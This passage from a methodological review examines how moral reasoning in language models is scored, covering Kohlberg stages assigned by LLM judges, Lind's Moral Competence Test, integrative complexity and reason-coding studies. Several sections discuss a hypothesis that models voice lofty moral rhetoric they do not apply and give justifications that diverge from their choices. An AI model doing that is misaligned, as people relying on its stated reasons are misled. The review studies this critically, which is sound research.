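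The judge placed 86 per cent of the answers at Stages 5 and 6. The models' average stages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B Thinking, with GPT-4o at 5.22 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 5.56. Larger models tended to score slightly higher, but even Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17.

The prompts made little difference. The average was 5.20 for the plain request, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt, and these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that post-conventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out", but the experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because none of the three prompts encouraged lower-stage reasoning. Asking models to answer as a police officer or a ten-year-old would have been a harder test. Han's experiment with King's letter suggests that a suitable prompt can change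 the kind of reasons a model gives.

Written answers also seem to be more post-conventional than rankings. GPT-4o's written answers were nearly all at Stages 5 and 6, but on DIT2 it gave only 44 to 59 per cent of its ranking points to post-conventional statements. People, by contrast, usually show less post-conventional reasoning in interviews than on the DIT. The comparison is rough because the judge gave each answer a single main stage. An answer in which six reasons out of ten are post-conventional could therefore count as Stage 5, while a P score would also reflect the other four.

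### The missing human baseline

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* describes the models' results as roughly the inverse of the human pattern:

| Stage | Models' answers | "Typical human" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The researchers say the human baseline comes from the Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018), in which people online chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected choices rather than reasons, so nobody could have used it to identify people's stages of moral reasoning. In an appendix the researchers also mention "the broader moral development literature", but they do not say which studies supplied the percentages.

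The figures for Stage 6 are especially doubtful, because Kohlberg's final scoring manual leaves that stage out. A scorer who followed the manual could not have placed 5 per cent of people or 31 per cent of the models' answers there. Combining the top two stages avoids this problem and still leaves a large gap, with 86 per cent for models against about 20 per cent for people. Models quite plausibly write in post-conventional terms more often than most adults do, since Kohlberg's interviewers rarely heard such reasoning. But the size of the gap will be unknown until people answer the same six dilemmas in writing and the same judge scores them. A third of the models' answers also came from the philosopher prompt, and human philosophers would also differ from the average adult.

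The study summarizes the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they have no stage in common. The calculation starts by averaging the two columns, stage by stage, to get a mixture M. Then

JSD = H(M) − ½H(models) − ½H(people),

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread over the stages. For the table above,

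JSD = 2.172 − ½(1.549) − ½(2.085) ≈ 0.36 bits,

and its square root, which some software reports instead, is about 0.60.

The study reports a mean of 0.71 across the models. A mean over models can be higher than the pooled value because pooling hides the differences between them. If one model always answered at Stage 5 and another always at Stage 6, their combined answers would be spread over two stages and would look more like human answers than either model's do alone. But even if every model always answered at a single stage, the pooled percentages would allow a mean of only about 0.70 bits, so the 0.71 is easier to explain as an average of square roots.

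Other figures in the study are harder to reconcile. One chart puts the models' divergences between about 0.20 and 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60. A divergence of 0.20 bits would require a model to give more than a quarter of its answers below Stage 5, but the researchers also report that every model gave over 80 per cent of its answers at Stage 5 or above. In another chart, only two models gave any Stage 4 answers, at about 11 per cent each, which would make Stage 4 less than 2 per cent of all answers, not the 10 per cent in the table. The main finding still holds because every version of the data shows the models answering mostly at Stages 5 and 6, but the exact percentages and divergences are not very reliable.

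### Did the judges agree?

To check the scoring, the researchers compared three LLM judges. GPT-4 gave an average stage of 5.42, Claude Sonnet 5.47 and Llama-3 5.35. They treat these similar averages as evidence of reliability, but judges can have the same average while scoring individual answers differently. For example, if one judge places the first five of ten answers at Stage 5 and the last five at Stage 6, and a second judge does the reverse, both average 5.5 even though their scores differ on every answer.

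A proper check would measure how often two judges assign the same stage to an answer, and correct for chance agreement. The correction matters here because so many answers fall into just two of the stages. Two judges assigning stages at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would still agree about 41 per cent of the time.

No human coders checked the stages that the judges assigned. The researchers acknowledge that the judges were also trained on feedback and may respond to post-conventional rhetoric, and they recommend comparing the judges with human coders. Kohlberg's scorers were also tempted to reward vocabulary, but his interviewers could ask what a person meant by a right to life. The researchers asked the models no follow-up questions. If an answer only mentioned the right to life, the judge had to guess whether it came from Stage 4 or Stage 5 reasoning.

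One easy test would be to rewrite a Stage 3 argument in the language of dignity and rights, and a Stage 5 argument in plain words. A judge that scores the reasoning should give each argument the same stage as before.

### Choices that do not fit the stated stage

The researchers also compared each answer's stage with the action it recommended. The two were strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models repeatedly gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments for actions that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling". It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two models trained specifically for reasoning.

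Arguing for one thing and choosing another would be a more serious failing in a model than sounding too grand, but the way the study assigns stages to actions is questionable. Each of Kohlberg's lower stages can support either verdict, and people at Stage 5 often hesitate to break the law. Yet the study's charts divide actions into rule-breaking and rule-following, and treat rule-breaking as the principled choice that should accompany post-conventional reasoning. Under this coding, a model that tells Heinz to respect a fair legal process counts as inconsistent even if its argument leads directly to that verdict.

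The doctor dilemma, in which nearly all the models chose to follow the rule, shows how misleading the coding can be. If the rule is that doctors tell patients the truth, a model could without contradiction defend following it with an ordinary Stage 5 argument, that the patient has a right to decide about her own treatment.

There would be a real mismatch if a model wrote that life always outranks property and then advised Heinz not to steal, without mentioning any other consideration. To find such cases, someone has to read each argument and judge whether it supports the recommended act. Until then, the study gives a reason to look for incoherence but hasn't established how common it is.

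### The moral ventriloquism hypothesis

The researchers observed that models write post-conventional language. From the unusual distribution of stages, the mismatches between stages and choices, and the similarity of each model's stages across dilemmas, they infer that this language is moral ventriloquism (rhetoric without the reasoning behind it).

They also concede that the argument may be circular. Developers reward models for answers that respect rights and avoid harm, and Kohlberg's highest stages describe much the same concerns. A model trained on that feedback would score high even if it had only learned to imitate moral reasoning, so high scores alone don't show that it can reason well.

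As a partial control, the researchers point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they say received less training on moral feedback. They report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and had lower stage scores than comparable general models. The vocabulary finding may well hold, but the scores do not support the claim about stages. The coding model averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, the general model closest to it in size, averaged 5.00, the lowest of all 13 models. Training type also had no statistically significant overall effect on stage. The control is therefore weak evidence that feedback training produces the high stages.

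A better control would compare one model before and after post-training. If the stage of its answers rose sharply while its ability to apply a principle to new cases stayed the same, that would support the ventriloquism hypothesis. Researchers would still have to check that the earlier version understood the task. GPT-3's near-random score on the DIT isn't evidence of this kind, because the model also struggled to follow the instructions.

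The absence of a developmental trajectory is even weaker evidence. The researchers looked for one by comparing small models with large ones, but a small model is not an earlier stage of a large one. Comparing successive versions of a single model during training would be closer to Kohlberg's repeated interviews with the same boys. A model could also, in principle, reason well without having passed through the stages in the order children do.

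### Is consistency a sign of structure or rigidity?

Colby and Kohlberg found that most of a person's reasons fell at one stage across several dilemmas, and they took this as evidence that the stage was a real structure in the person's thinking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* finds similar consistency in language models but interprets it as evidence that the models are not reasoning about the dilemmas at all.

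The researchers could reply that people are less consistent than Kohlberg thought. According to *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2*, the neo-Kohlbergians (Rest and others who revised Kohlberg's model) argued that people do not always rely on one level, and Krebs and Denton found lower-stage reasoning about everyday problems. But all six dilemmas in the model study are hypothetical, and Kohlberg's participants were also consistent on hypothetical dilemmas. The study reports consistency above 0.90 for every model and well below 0.60 for humans, but it does not identify the research behind the human figure. One of its charts also contradicts the claim about models, showing notably low consistency for DeepSeek V3.1.

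Two answers can be scored at the same stage and still differ. A model can defend stealing food by appealing to the right to life and defend keeping a promise by appealing to the trust that contracts require, and a judge could place both arguments at Stage 5. The models' choices did depend on the problem, since nearly all of them broke the rule in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas and followed it in the doctor dilemma. GPT-4's P scores also differed widely between two DIT stories, at 87 and 31.

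The researchers propose testing models on dilemmas where the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct action. Few moral dilemmas have an action that everyone would accept as logically correct, but researchers can judge a model's choices against the principle it states. If a model argues that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife's right to life outweighs the druggist's right to property, a researcher could change the facts so that in one version the drug does not work, in another the wife has refused treatment, and in another the druggist needs the last dose for his own child. Other versions would change only the names, the country and the price.

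If the model applies its principle, its argument should change when the drug stops working or a second life is at stake, and stay the same when only the names change. If it has learned a fixed way of talking, it will keep citing the wife's right to life even when that right no longer supports the theft. Scorers would have to check whether each argument fits the facts, because if they recorded only the stage, either kind of model could get a 5 on every answer. People should answer the same versions, with their answers mixed in with the models' so that the scorers don't know which are which. If people are just as consistent on these dilemmas, the models' consistency is no evidence against their reasoning.

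## Can structure be scored without favouring one side or one moral outlook?

Two methods score structure without favouring either side of a moral question. Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test (MCT) measures how far people judge arguments by the kind of reasoning in them, whichever side the arguments support. Integrative complexity measures how far a text distinguishes several perspectives and connects them. Neither is neutral between moral outlooks, because both can give low scores to people who think one simple principle settles the question.

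### Judging the other side's arguments

Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, argues that earlier tests moved away from what Kohlberg set out to measure, the capacity to judge and act by one's own moral principles. The DIT and Kohlberg's later scoring manual compare each answer with an outside standard and score answers one at a time, which hides the pattern among them. Lind thinks a test of competence should contain a task that people can fail. Experiments by Keasey (1974) had suggested a suitable task, recognizing the quality of arguments one disagrees with, because most people seemed bad at it.

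The test has two stories. In the first, workers suspect that their managers are spying on them with cameras and microphones, and the company denies it. Two workers break into an office and take tapes that prove the spying. In the second, a woman with cancer, weak and in severe pain, asks her doctor for a lethal dose of morphine, and he gives it to her. Respondents say how far they agree with the decision in each story. They then rate six arguments for the decision and six against it, from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept). Each set of six has one argument from each of Kohlberg's six stages.

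Nadolny, Bruns and colleagues (2024), in *Moral competency of students at a german medical school*, gave the test to medical students in Halle. The students tended to reject the argument that the woman would have died anyway and the overdose took little effort, and to accept the argument that the doctor had to follow his conscience. Both arguments support the doctor, so someone who agrees with him can easily prefer the argument from conscience. It is harder for that person to rate a principled argument against the doctor above a weak one in his favour.

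### How the C score works

The C score is the percentage of the variation in a person's 24 ratings that comes from the stage of the arguments:

C = 100 × (variation due to stage) / (total variation).

A smaller example shows the calculation. Suppose someone who agrees with the doctor rates just four arguments.

| | For the doctor | Against the doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stage argument | +4 | +1 | 2.5 |
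| Low-stage argument | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Average | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the overall average of 0.5: 3.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 3.5² = 25. The variation due to stage is the same sum with each rating replaced by the average for its row. Every row average lies 2 points from 0.5, so this sum is 4 × 2² = 16. The remaining 9 comes from the side each argument takes. The score is therefore C = 100 × 16/25 = 64.

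Someone who gives +4 to both arguments for the doctor and −4 to both arguments against him scores 0, because the two row averages are equal. Someone who thinks the doctor was wrong can score just as high as someone who thinks he was right.

The score also doesn't depend on which stage a person prefers. If every sign in the table were reversed, the respondent would like the low-stage arguments and dislike the high-stage ones, but C would still be 64. A person who always asks what he can get away with, and applies this standard equally to both sides, counts as highly competent. Lind replies that the test also reports the average rating for each stage, and that people with high C scores prefer the higher stages more clearly. If so, high scorers who prefer the low stages are rare. But this pattern comes from human data and shouldn't be assumed to hold for a language model.

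### What a random answer scores

Average C scores rarely exceed 30, which Lind takes to mean that most people judge arguments mainly, or even solely, by whether they agree with them. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* reports his scoring bands, in which a score below 5 indicates no moral competence, 20 to 29.9 is sufficient, and 30 or more is high.

Under these bands, someone who rated at random would on average have "sufficient" moral competence. The four ratings for one stage will hardly ever average exactly the same as the four for another, so chance alone creates some variation between stages. With 24 ratings in six groups, its expected share of the total variation is (6 − 1)/(24 − 1), or about 22 per cent. A score near 0 is more informative, because it requires consistently rating by something other than stage, usually by side. A score of about 22 could come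 from rating partly by stage and partly by side, or from giving the ratings no thought at all.

Chance matters even more when researchers score one story at a time. The Halle students averaged 32.5 overall in the first survey, well above the figure for random ratings. Their averages for the single stories were 46.8 and 49.6, compared with about 45 for random ratings of 12 arguments. Nadolny and colleagues also report that 78 per cent of the students had scores at least eight points apart on the two stories, a pattern known as moral segmentation. Random ratings would produce a gap that large about as often, so the figure is little evidence that the students reasoned differently about work and medicine.

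### Does the score measure competence?

Evidence on reliability is limited, partly because Lind rejects the usual measures. *Impact of goal orientation on moral competence development in youth* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 for the Polish version. Alpha is high when people who rate some items highly also rate the others highly, which is not the kind of consistency C measures. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?* describes the Chinese version as having no classical psychometric properties. Lind objects that test makers raise reliability by dropping items that do not fit, which protects their model from contrary evidence. He is right about that danger, but people still need to be tested twice, because a C score that fell from 40 to 15 in an uneventful week could not describe a lasting ability. Lind says that researchers should use the test only to evaluate programmes, never individuals.

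He would rather judge the test by whether it confirms predictions from Kohlberg's theory. One prediction is that people will prefer the six kinds of argument in the order of the stages. There are 720 possible orders, and Lind reports that studies have almost always found the predicted one. Ratings of neighbouring stages should also correlate more highly than ratings of distant ones, and they usually do. These results support the choice of arguments but provide little evidence about whether C measures competence.

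In experiments on faking, Emler's conservative students raised their P scores when they answered as a radical would, but Lind reports that similar instructions do not raise C scores. This suggests that C depends on something people cannot adopt on request, though they may also fail to raise it because they don't guess what the researcher is scoring. Telling participants the scoring formula first would distinguish between these explanations.

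Scores do not always rise with education. Lind's followers count a correlation with education as a sign that a translation is valid, and the Polish version met this criterion. But *Exploring moral competence regression* found that medical students averaged 29.4 in their first year and 21.9 in their last. In Halle, the score of the group that took the ethics course between the two surveys fell from 29.8 to 27.8. Lind attributes such declines to a lack of opportunities to use moral competence, and says that well-run dilemma discussions can raise it. He may be right, but if rising scores count as evidence for the test while falling scores are blamed only on the school, we cannot use education to check whether the test works. Older students may also have learned the rules on euthanasia and started rejecting every argument for the doctor, which would lower their scores without making them worse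 at judging arguments.

The most damaging criticism comes from Donald Biggs and Robert Colesante (2015), whose abstract appears in *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, a guide to the instrument. In two American samples totalling 772 people, they confirmed Lind's predictions about the stages. But once they controlled for which stages people preferred, those with higher C scores had less democratic attitudes and were more dogmatic. This would be expected if part of the score reflects rigidity, because the answers of someone who applies the same kind of reason to everything will vary little except by stage. Faiciuc (2023) found in three studies that a different test of moral reasoning tracked impartial concern for others better than the MCT did.

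Treating judgement by side as a failure also raises a problem in principle. A nurse who believes that nobody may ever take an innocent life would reject all six arguments for the doctor, because to her none of them could justify killing, and accept the six against him. She would be applying her own moral principle, as Lind's definition of competence requires, but her score for that story would be close to 0. Lind could reply that she should still see that an argument from compassion is better than one from convenience. But respondents rate how far they accept each argument, and she accepts neither.

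This does not seem to distort scores much in practice. *Exploring moral competence regression* found no statistically significant link between C and how religious students said they were. *Relation between Social Conservatism* found only weak correlations between the test's scores and political orientation. Self-rated religiosity is a crude stand-in for a belief like the nurse's, though. A more direct study would compare people who do and don't hold such a belief.

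### Giving the test to chatbots

Few researchers have given the MCT to language models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychometric work on these models, includes the DIT among its moral tests but not the MCT. In the most detailed study, *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024), Rashid, Skelly and colleagues ran the test 50 times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mid-2023. GPT-3.5 averaged 19.3 and GPT-4 averaged 29.0. The researchers call both scores medium and comparable to those of trainee doctors, and they treat GPT-4's higher score as progress.

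GPT-3.5's average C score was slightly below the 22 expected from random ratings, while GPT-4's was clearly above it. GPT-3.5's ratings were not random, since they clearly favoured Stage 6 arguments and were lowest for Stage 2 arguments, but the C score alone does not show this.

On the workers' story, GPT-3.5's average ratings depended more on an argument's stage than GPT-4's did, which complicates the claim of progress. GPT-4 rated arguments against the workers 2.9 on average and arguments for them 0.7. Lind's formula, applied to GPT-4's averages, attributes 63 per cent of the variation to side and 31 per cent to stage. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 19 and 54 per cent. GPT-3.5's ratings also varied much more between runs, with standard deviations for a single argument of up to 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4. Part of GPT-4's higher C score may therefore come from giving similar ratings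 on every run.

Bajpai, Sameer and Fatima (2025) found that people consistently outscored ChatGPT and other chatbots on the same test. This need not conflict with Rashid's comparison, because whether people or chatbots score higher depends on which people take part. GPT-4's score of 29 is above the average of the final-year medical students and below that of the students in Halle.

The test may also have been in the models' training data. Lind notes that it has barely changed in 44 years, and *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) drew on its stories to build UniMoral, a benchmark for language models. A model trained on text about the MCT could recognize a Stage 5 argument and rate it highly for that reason. The test is hard for people because they must give credit to arguments that go against what they believe. A model may be able to label arguments correctly without being swayed by beliefs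 of its own, in which case a high C score would measure classification. The test also supplies the arguments. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models did worse than people when they had to pick out the morally relevant features themselves.

A sound study would start with new stories. The researchers would write each argument twice, once in plain words and once in lofty ones, to measure the effect of wording. In each of many runs, the model would give its verdict first and then rate the arguments in random order. The researchers would report the average rating for each stage and how much of the variation in ratings came from stage, side, wording and chance. They would also shuffle the stage labels to find the score that chance produces.

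Testing whether arguments influence the model's verdict would take another experiment. After the model has taken a side, the researchers could show it one argument against its verdict and ask again. If strong arguments change its verdict more often than weak ones of equal length and polish, its ratings reflect more than an ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones. People should do the same task, since strong arguments may not change their verdicts more often either.

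### The same opinion at four levels of complexity

Integrative complexity doesn't use stages. A scorer reads a passage for differentiation, which means recognizing more than one perspective on the issue, and integration, which means saying how those perspectives are connected. Scores run from 1 to 7, and a passage that shows partial signs of the next odd level gets the even score just below it. Two answers that both tell Heinz to steal the drug can therefore get different scores.

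| Level | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Heinz should steal the drug. His wife's life is at stake, and that is all there is to it. |
| 3 | Heinz should steal the drug, because his wife will die without it. The druggist sees it differently. He made the drug and has a right to be paid. But Heinz should still take it. |
| 5 | Heinz should steal the drug. The druggist has a right to be paid, but payment can wait and Heinz's wife can't. If Heinz takes the drug now and pays over time, he saves her and still respects the druggist's claim. |
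| 7 | Heinz should steal the drug and pay later. Societies protect property partly so that people will develop drugs, and drugs are worth developing because they save lives, so each claim depends on the other. If anyone could take drugs freely, there would be fewer of them. If owners could let people die for lack of money, the public would stop defending their rights. Where insurance covers urgent treatment, the claims rarely collide. Heinz has none, so theft with repayment does the least harm to both. |

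At level 3, the writer mentions the druggist's view and then drops it. At level 5, the writer finds a course of action that meets both claims, and at level 7 explains why the claims depend on each other and when they conflict. A writer could also defend not taking the drug at any of these levels.

### Scoring by hand and by computer

Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, note that scorers need several weeks of intensive training. Trainees normally qualify by reaching a correlation of about .85 with expert scores on a set of test passages. Scorers at that level agree well on which passages are more complex, but they can still differ about a single passage. The scoring handbook permits a difference of up to two levels, which can be the difference between listing perspectives and connecting them. Researchers then average the scores.

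Because training scorers is costly, researchers have automated the scoring, although the handbook warned that simple rules for counting content would not work. AutoIC, a program that Conway and colleagues introduced in 2014, counts and weights words and phrases that tend to signal differentiation or integration. Robertson and colleagues trained a classifier that also uses grammar, on the theory that complexity lies in how people put ideas together. On the official test for human scorers, they report an F1 score, which rewards assigning the exact level, almost 25 per cent higher than earlier programs achieved. But the test has only 30 passages, and AutoIC's errors were smaller, with a mean squared error of 1.33 compared with 1.80 for the best of the new versions they list.

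Both programs perform poorly at the top of the scale, where there are few examples to learn from. In the larger set of training passages, AutoIC identified only 5 of the 37 passages at level 4 and 1 of the 20 at level 5. Integration begins at level 4, so the programs are weakest at detecting what separates a connected argument from a list of viewpoints. Longer passages also tend to get higher scores. Robertson and colleagues tried to limit this by recording only whether a key phrase appeared in a passage, not how often.

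Hierarchical complexity is a related attempt to measure reasoning independently of its content. In the psychologist Michael Commons's model, reasoning is one order higher when it organizes two or more pieces of reasoning from the order below. A child may state a rule, an older child may compare two rules, and an adult may use a general principle to decide between systems of rules. Theo Dawson and colleagues scored the same moral interviews by hierarchical complexity and by Kohlberg's manual, and the two sets of scores correlated at about .9 after allowing for measurement error. The participants ranged from children to adults, which makes high correlations easier to get. Even so, much of what Kohlberg's scorers called moral development may be growth in the general complexity of thought. The stages would then be less partisan than their critics feared, but also less specific to morality.

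### A complex defence of a bad act

A complexity score doesn't measure whether an argument is good. Suppose a governor wants to expel a minority from his province. He writes that the minority wants to keep its homes and the majority wants to feel safe. He argues that safety would bring investment, which would pay for new homes elsewhere, and that separation would end the violence that threatens both groups. He concludes that expulsion serves everyone's long-term interests. This passage would score about 5, because it states two perspectives and connects them. A critic who rightly replies that nobody may drive people from their homes because of who they are would score 1.

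The critic may have thought about the governor's case for years and concluded that it deserves no weight. Her sentence does not show that thinking, and a scorer can rate only what is on the page. Integrative complexity is therefore neutral between stealing the drug and leaving it, but it gives lower scores to people who reject trade-offs than to people who look for them. This bias matters most when one side of a dispute has no merit.

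### What complexity would measure in a model

Few studies seem to have scored language models for integrative complexity, but research on their prose suggests how they would score. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that articles by models expressed less certainty than articles by people and used more words associated with thinking and explaining. They were also harder to read and presented less evidence. A program that counts qualifying and connecting words could well score such articles higher than those written by people. Chatbots also tend to mention both sides of an issue unprompted, which is enough for a score of 3.

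The form of moral reasoning can change without changing the verdict. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026), 217 students discussed whom a self-driving car should protect. Some groups had three people, and others had two people and an undisclosed chatbot. Groups with a supportive chatbot made more claims with supporting reasons and stated limits than the all-human groups did. Yet the students' final decisions depended mainly on their initial views, and the justifications they wrote afterwards were hardly more complex.

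To score models fairly, researchers would need human answers to the same dilemmas and scorers who don't know which answers came from models. They would also set the same word limit for everyone and rewrite some answers to remove hedges and connecting phrases while keeping the argument. If the rewritten answers scored much lower than the originals, that would show the scorers had been rating style.

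Changing the facts would again help, this time to show whether a model's answer depends on the connections it draws. The level 5 answer assumes that the druggist can wait for his money. If he will lose his shop unless someone pays him today, a model that repeats its plan for paying over time has reproduced the form of an integrated answer without using the connections in it.

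## How can the kinds of reasons in a justification, and their order, be measured?

Researchers measure the kinds and order of reasons by coding, which means splitting a text into units, such as sentences or claims, and labeling each unit from a fixed list. They check whether another coder would choose the same labels. Then they record how often each kind of reason occurs, the order in which the kinds appear, and how the reasons connect. Unlike a stage or complexity score, the result does not rank justifications.

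Two coders might label a five-sentence justification like this:

| Sentence | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heinz's wife will die without the drug. | Consequence | Consequence |
| 2. He promised to care for her when they married. | Duty | Duty |
| 3. The druggist would lose only the price of one dose. | Consequence | Consequence |
| 4. Theft is wrong, but letting her die is worse. | Duty | Consequence |
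| 5. So Heinz should steal the drug. | Verdict | Verdict |

The coders disagree only about sentence 4, which could mean that her death is a worse outcome than a theft, or that the duty to save a life outranks the duty not to steal. This changes every result. Coder A counts two of the four reasons as consequences and finds that the kind of reason changes at all three transitions. Coder B counts three as consequences and finds that the kind changes at two transitions.

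Frequency and order are separate measures. If the writer moved sentence 3 to follow sentence 1, coder A would still count two reasons of each kind, but only one change from one kind to the other. Neither measure shows how the reasons relate to each other, so a coder also has to record links, for example that sentences 1 to 3 support the theft, while sentence 4 raises an objection and answers it. Before they start, the coders need a rule for what counts as one reason, because sentence 4 contains two claims and could count as two.

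### Agreement between coders

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two coders would get by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two coders agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders label 20 reasons, and each calls 14 of them consequences and 6 duties. They agree on 16, or 80 per cent. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have been expected to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. So κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to three or more coders, using the average agreement between pairs.

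When an LLM judge assigns the labels, people usually check only a sample of them, and the size of that sample matters as much as the kappa.

### Duties and consequences in crash dilemmas

The largest study of this kind is by Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two people or groups. The versions vary the size of the groups and the victims' age, gender, social status and fitness. The researchers report testing 85 models.

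After reading about 100 answers, the researchers drew up a list of 16 reasons. They classed eight as consequentialist, meaning based on an act's outcomes, such as saving the most lives or the person with more years to live. They classed the other eight as deontological, meaning based on duties, rights or rules, such as treating everyone as equal or obeying the law. An LLM judge picked out the reasons in each answer and listed them in order of relevance. The first reason has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The score is the consequentialist share of the total weight minus the deontological share. If the judge lists equality first and the number of lives second, the deontological share is two thirds, the consequentialist share is one third, and the score is −0.33.

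Models either reasoned before they chose or chose first and explained afterwards. These are the average scores:

| Dilemmas about | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| All four | +0.05 | +0.23 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations shift towards consequences, which is clear in all four rows. They also conclude that chains of thought tend to favour duties, but the average score of +0.05 means that about 53 per cent of the reasons in the chains of thought were consequentialist. They favour duties only compared with the explanations. Without the dilemmas about age, which invite talk of remaining years of life, the average would be −0.05, so even its sign depends on the choice of dilemmas.

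The two conditions differed in more than the order of reasoning and choosing. Models asked for a "scratchpad" mostly wrote it first even when the instructions put the decision first, so the researchers renamed it "reasoning" in the decision-first condition. The models' tendency to save the larger group also differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Some of the change in reasons may therefore come from defending different choices. Comparing only answers with the same choice in the same dilemma would remove this problem.

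The researchers paired six models trained to reason at length with similar ordinary models. In five pairs the reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons, so deliberating before a choice doesn't always favour duties, either. They also compared four models before and after training on preferences between answers, a late part of post-training. Three moved towards duties, by 0.05 to 0.15, and the smallest model moved the other way. This resembles the comparison that could test the moral ventriloquism hypothesis, but the earlier versions had already gone through some post-training. A change in the kinds of reasons a model gives also doesn't show whether it can apply them.

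All the models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed. When one child and one old woman are in danger, counting lives doesn't favor either, so a model has to give some other reason. Calling a model a deontologist based on its average would therefore be misleading.

### Are the labels right?

Two graduate students checked the judge's labels. One coded 64 answers, and the judge's labels matched that student's fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (1 would mean that the judge found every reason the student found and added none). The students' kappa with each other was 0.81, which is high, but they had only eight answers in common, too few to tell whether the agreement would hold for the other 425,000 or so.

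The judge can mislabel a justification. In one published example, a model had to choose between saving five men and saving five homeless people. It wrote that a random choice would be least biased, but that it might be slightly better to save the group with the higher social standing. The judge gave this two labels, picking randomly and saving the underprivileged, and the second is the opposite of what the model had argued.

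Some of the list's classifications are also doubtful. It classes saving the person who has contributed more in the past as consequentialist, but the car's choice cannot affect past contributions, and rewarding people for them is closer to an appeal to desert. It classes treating everyone as equal as deontological, but utilitarians also give each person's welfare equal weight, and models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory. The counts of the 16 individual reasons are therefore safer to use than the division into consequentialist and deontological reasons.

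### Reasons in sequence

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, study the order of reasons. They gave 1,200 scenarios from three existing benchmarks to GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and asked for reasoning in exactly four steps. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, which appeal to duty, total welfare (utilitarianism), good character (virtue ethics), principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rules that self-interested people would agree on. The framework with the most points is dominant for that step.

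The dominant framework changed at 55.4 to 57.7 per cent of the transitions between steps, depending on the model. Only 16.4 to 17.8 per cent of answers kept the same framework throughout.

The changes are smaller than these figures suggest. The dominant framework typically got only 35 of the 100 points, compared with 20 under an even split, and it got more than half of them in about 8 per cent of steps. If duty gets 32 points and welfare 30 in one step, and the two scores swap in the next, this counts as a complete change of framework even though the reasoning has hardly changed. The researchers take the wide spread of points as a sign that models engage with several frameworks, but it could also arise if the scorer was unsure how to classify a step.

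People who repeated the scoring on a sample distributed points similarly, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means identical proportions. However, scorers can have a high cosine similarity and still disagree about which framework dominates. If one scorer gives the five frameworks 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, and another gives them 20, 25, 35, 15 and 5, their cosine similarity is 0.91, but the first framework dominates in one case and the third in the other. A kappa for the dominant framework would be a better check, because the rate of change depends only on that label.

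### Did the instructions create the pattern?

The researchers avoided words such as "duty" and "consequences" in their instructions so that the models would choose their own frameworks. But each step still had a different job, and the highest-scoring framework on average depended on the step:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the key moral issue | Duty | Virtue | Duty |
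| 2. Consider intentions and context | Duty | Virtue | Virtue |
| 3. Evaluate from multiple perspectives | Welfare | Welfare | Welfare |
| 4. Integrate into a final judgement | Duty | Virtue | Welfare |

An instruction to consider intentions naturally leads to reasons about character, and one to consider several perspectives leads to reasons about who gains and who loses. An answer that followed its model's column would change framework at two of the three transitions (67 per cent), more often than the models actually did. The differences between the steps' instructions could therefore explain most of the changes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of step 3 may invite weighing of costs and benefits.

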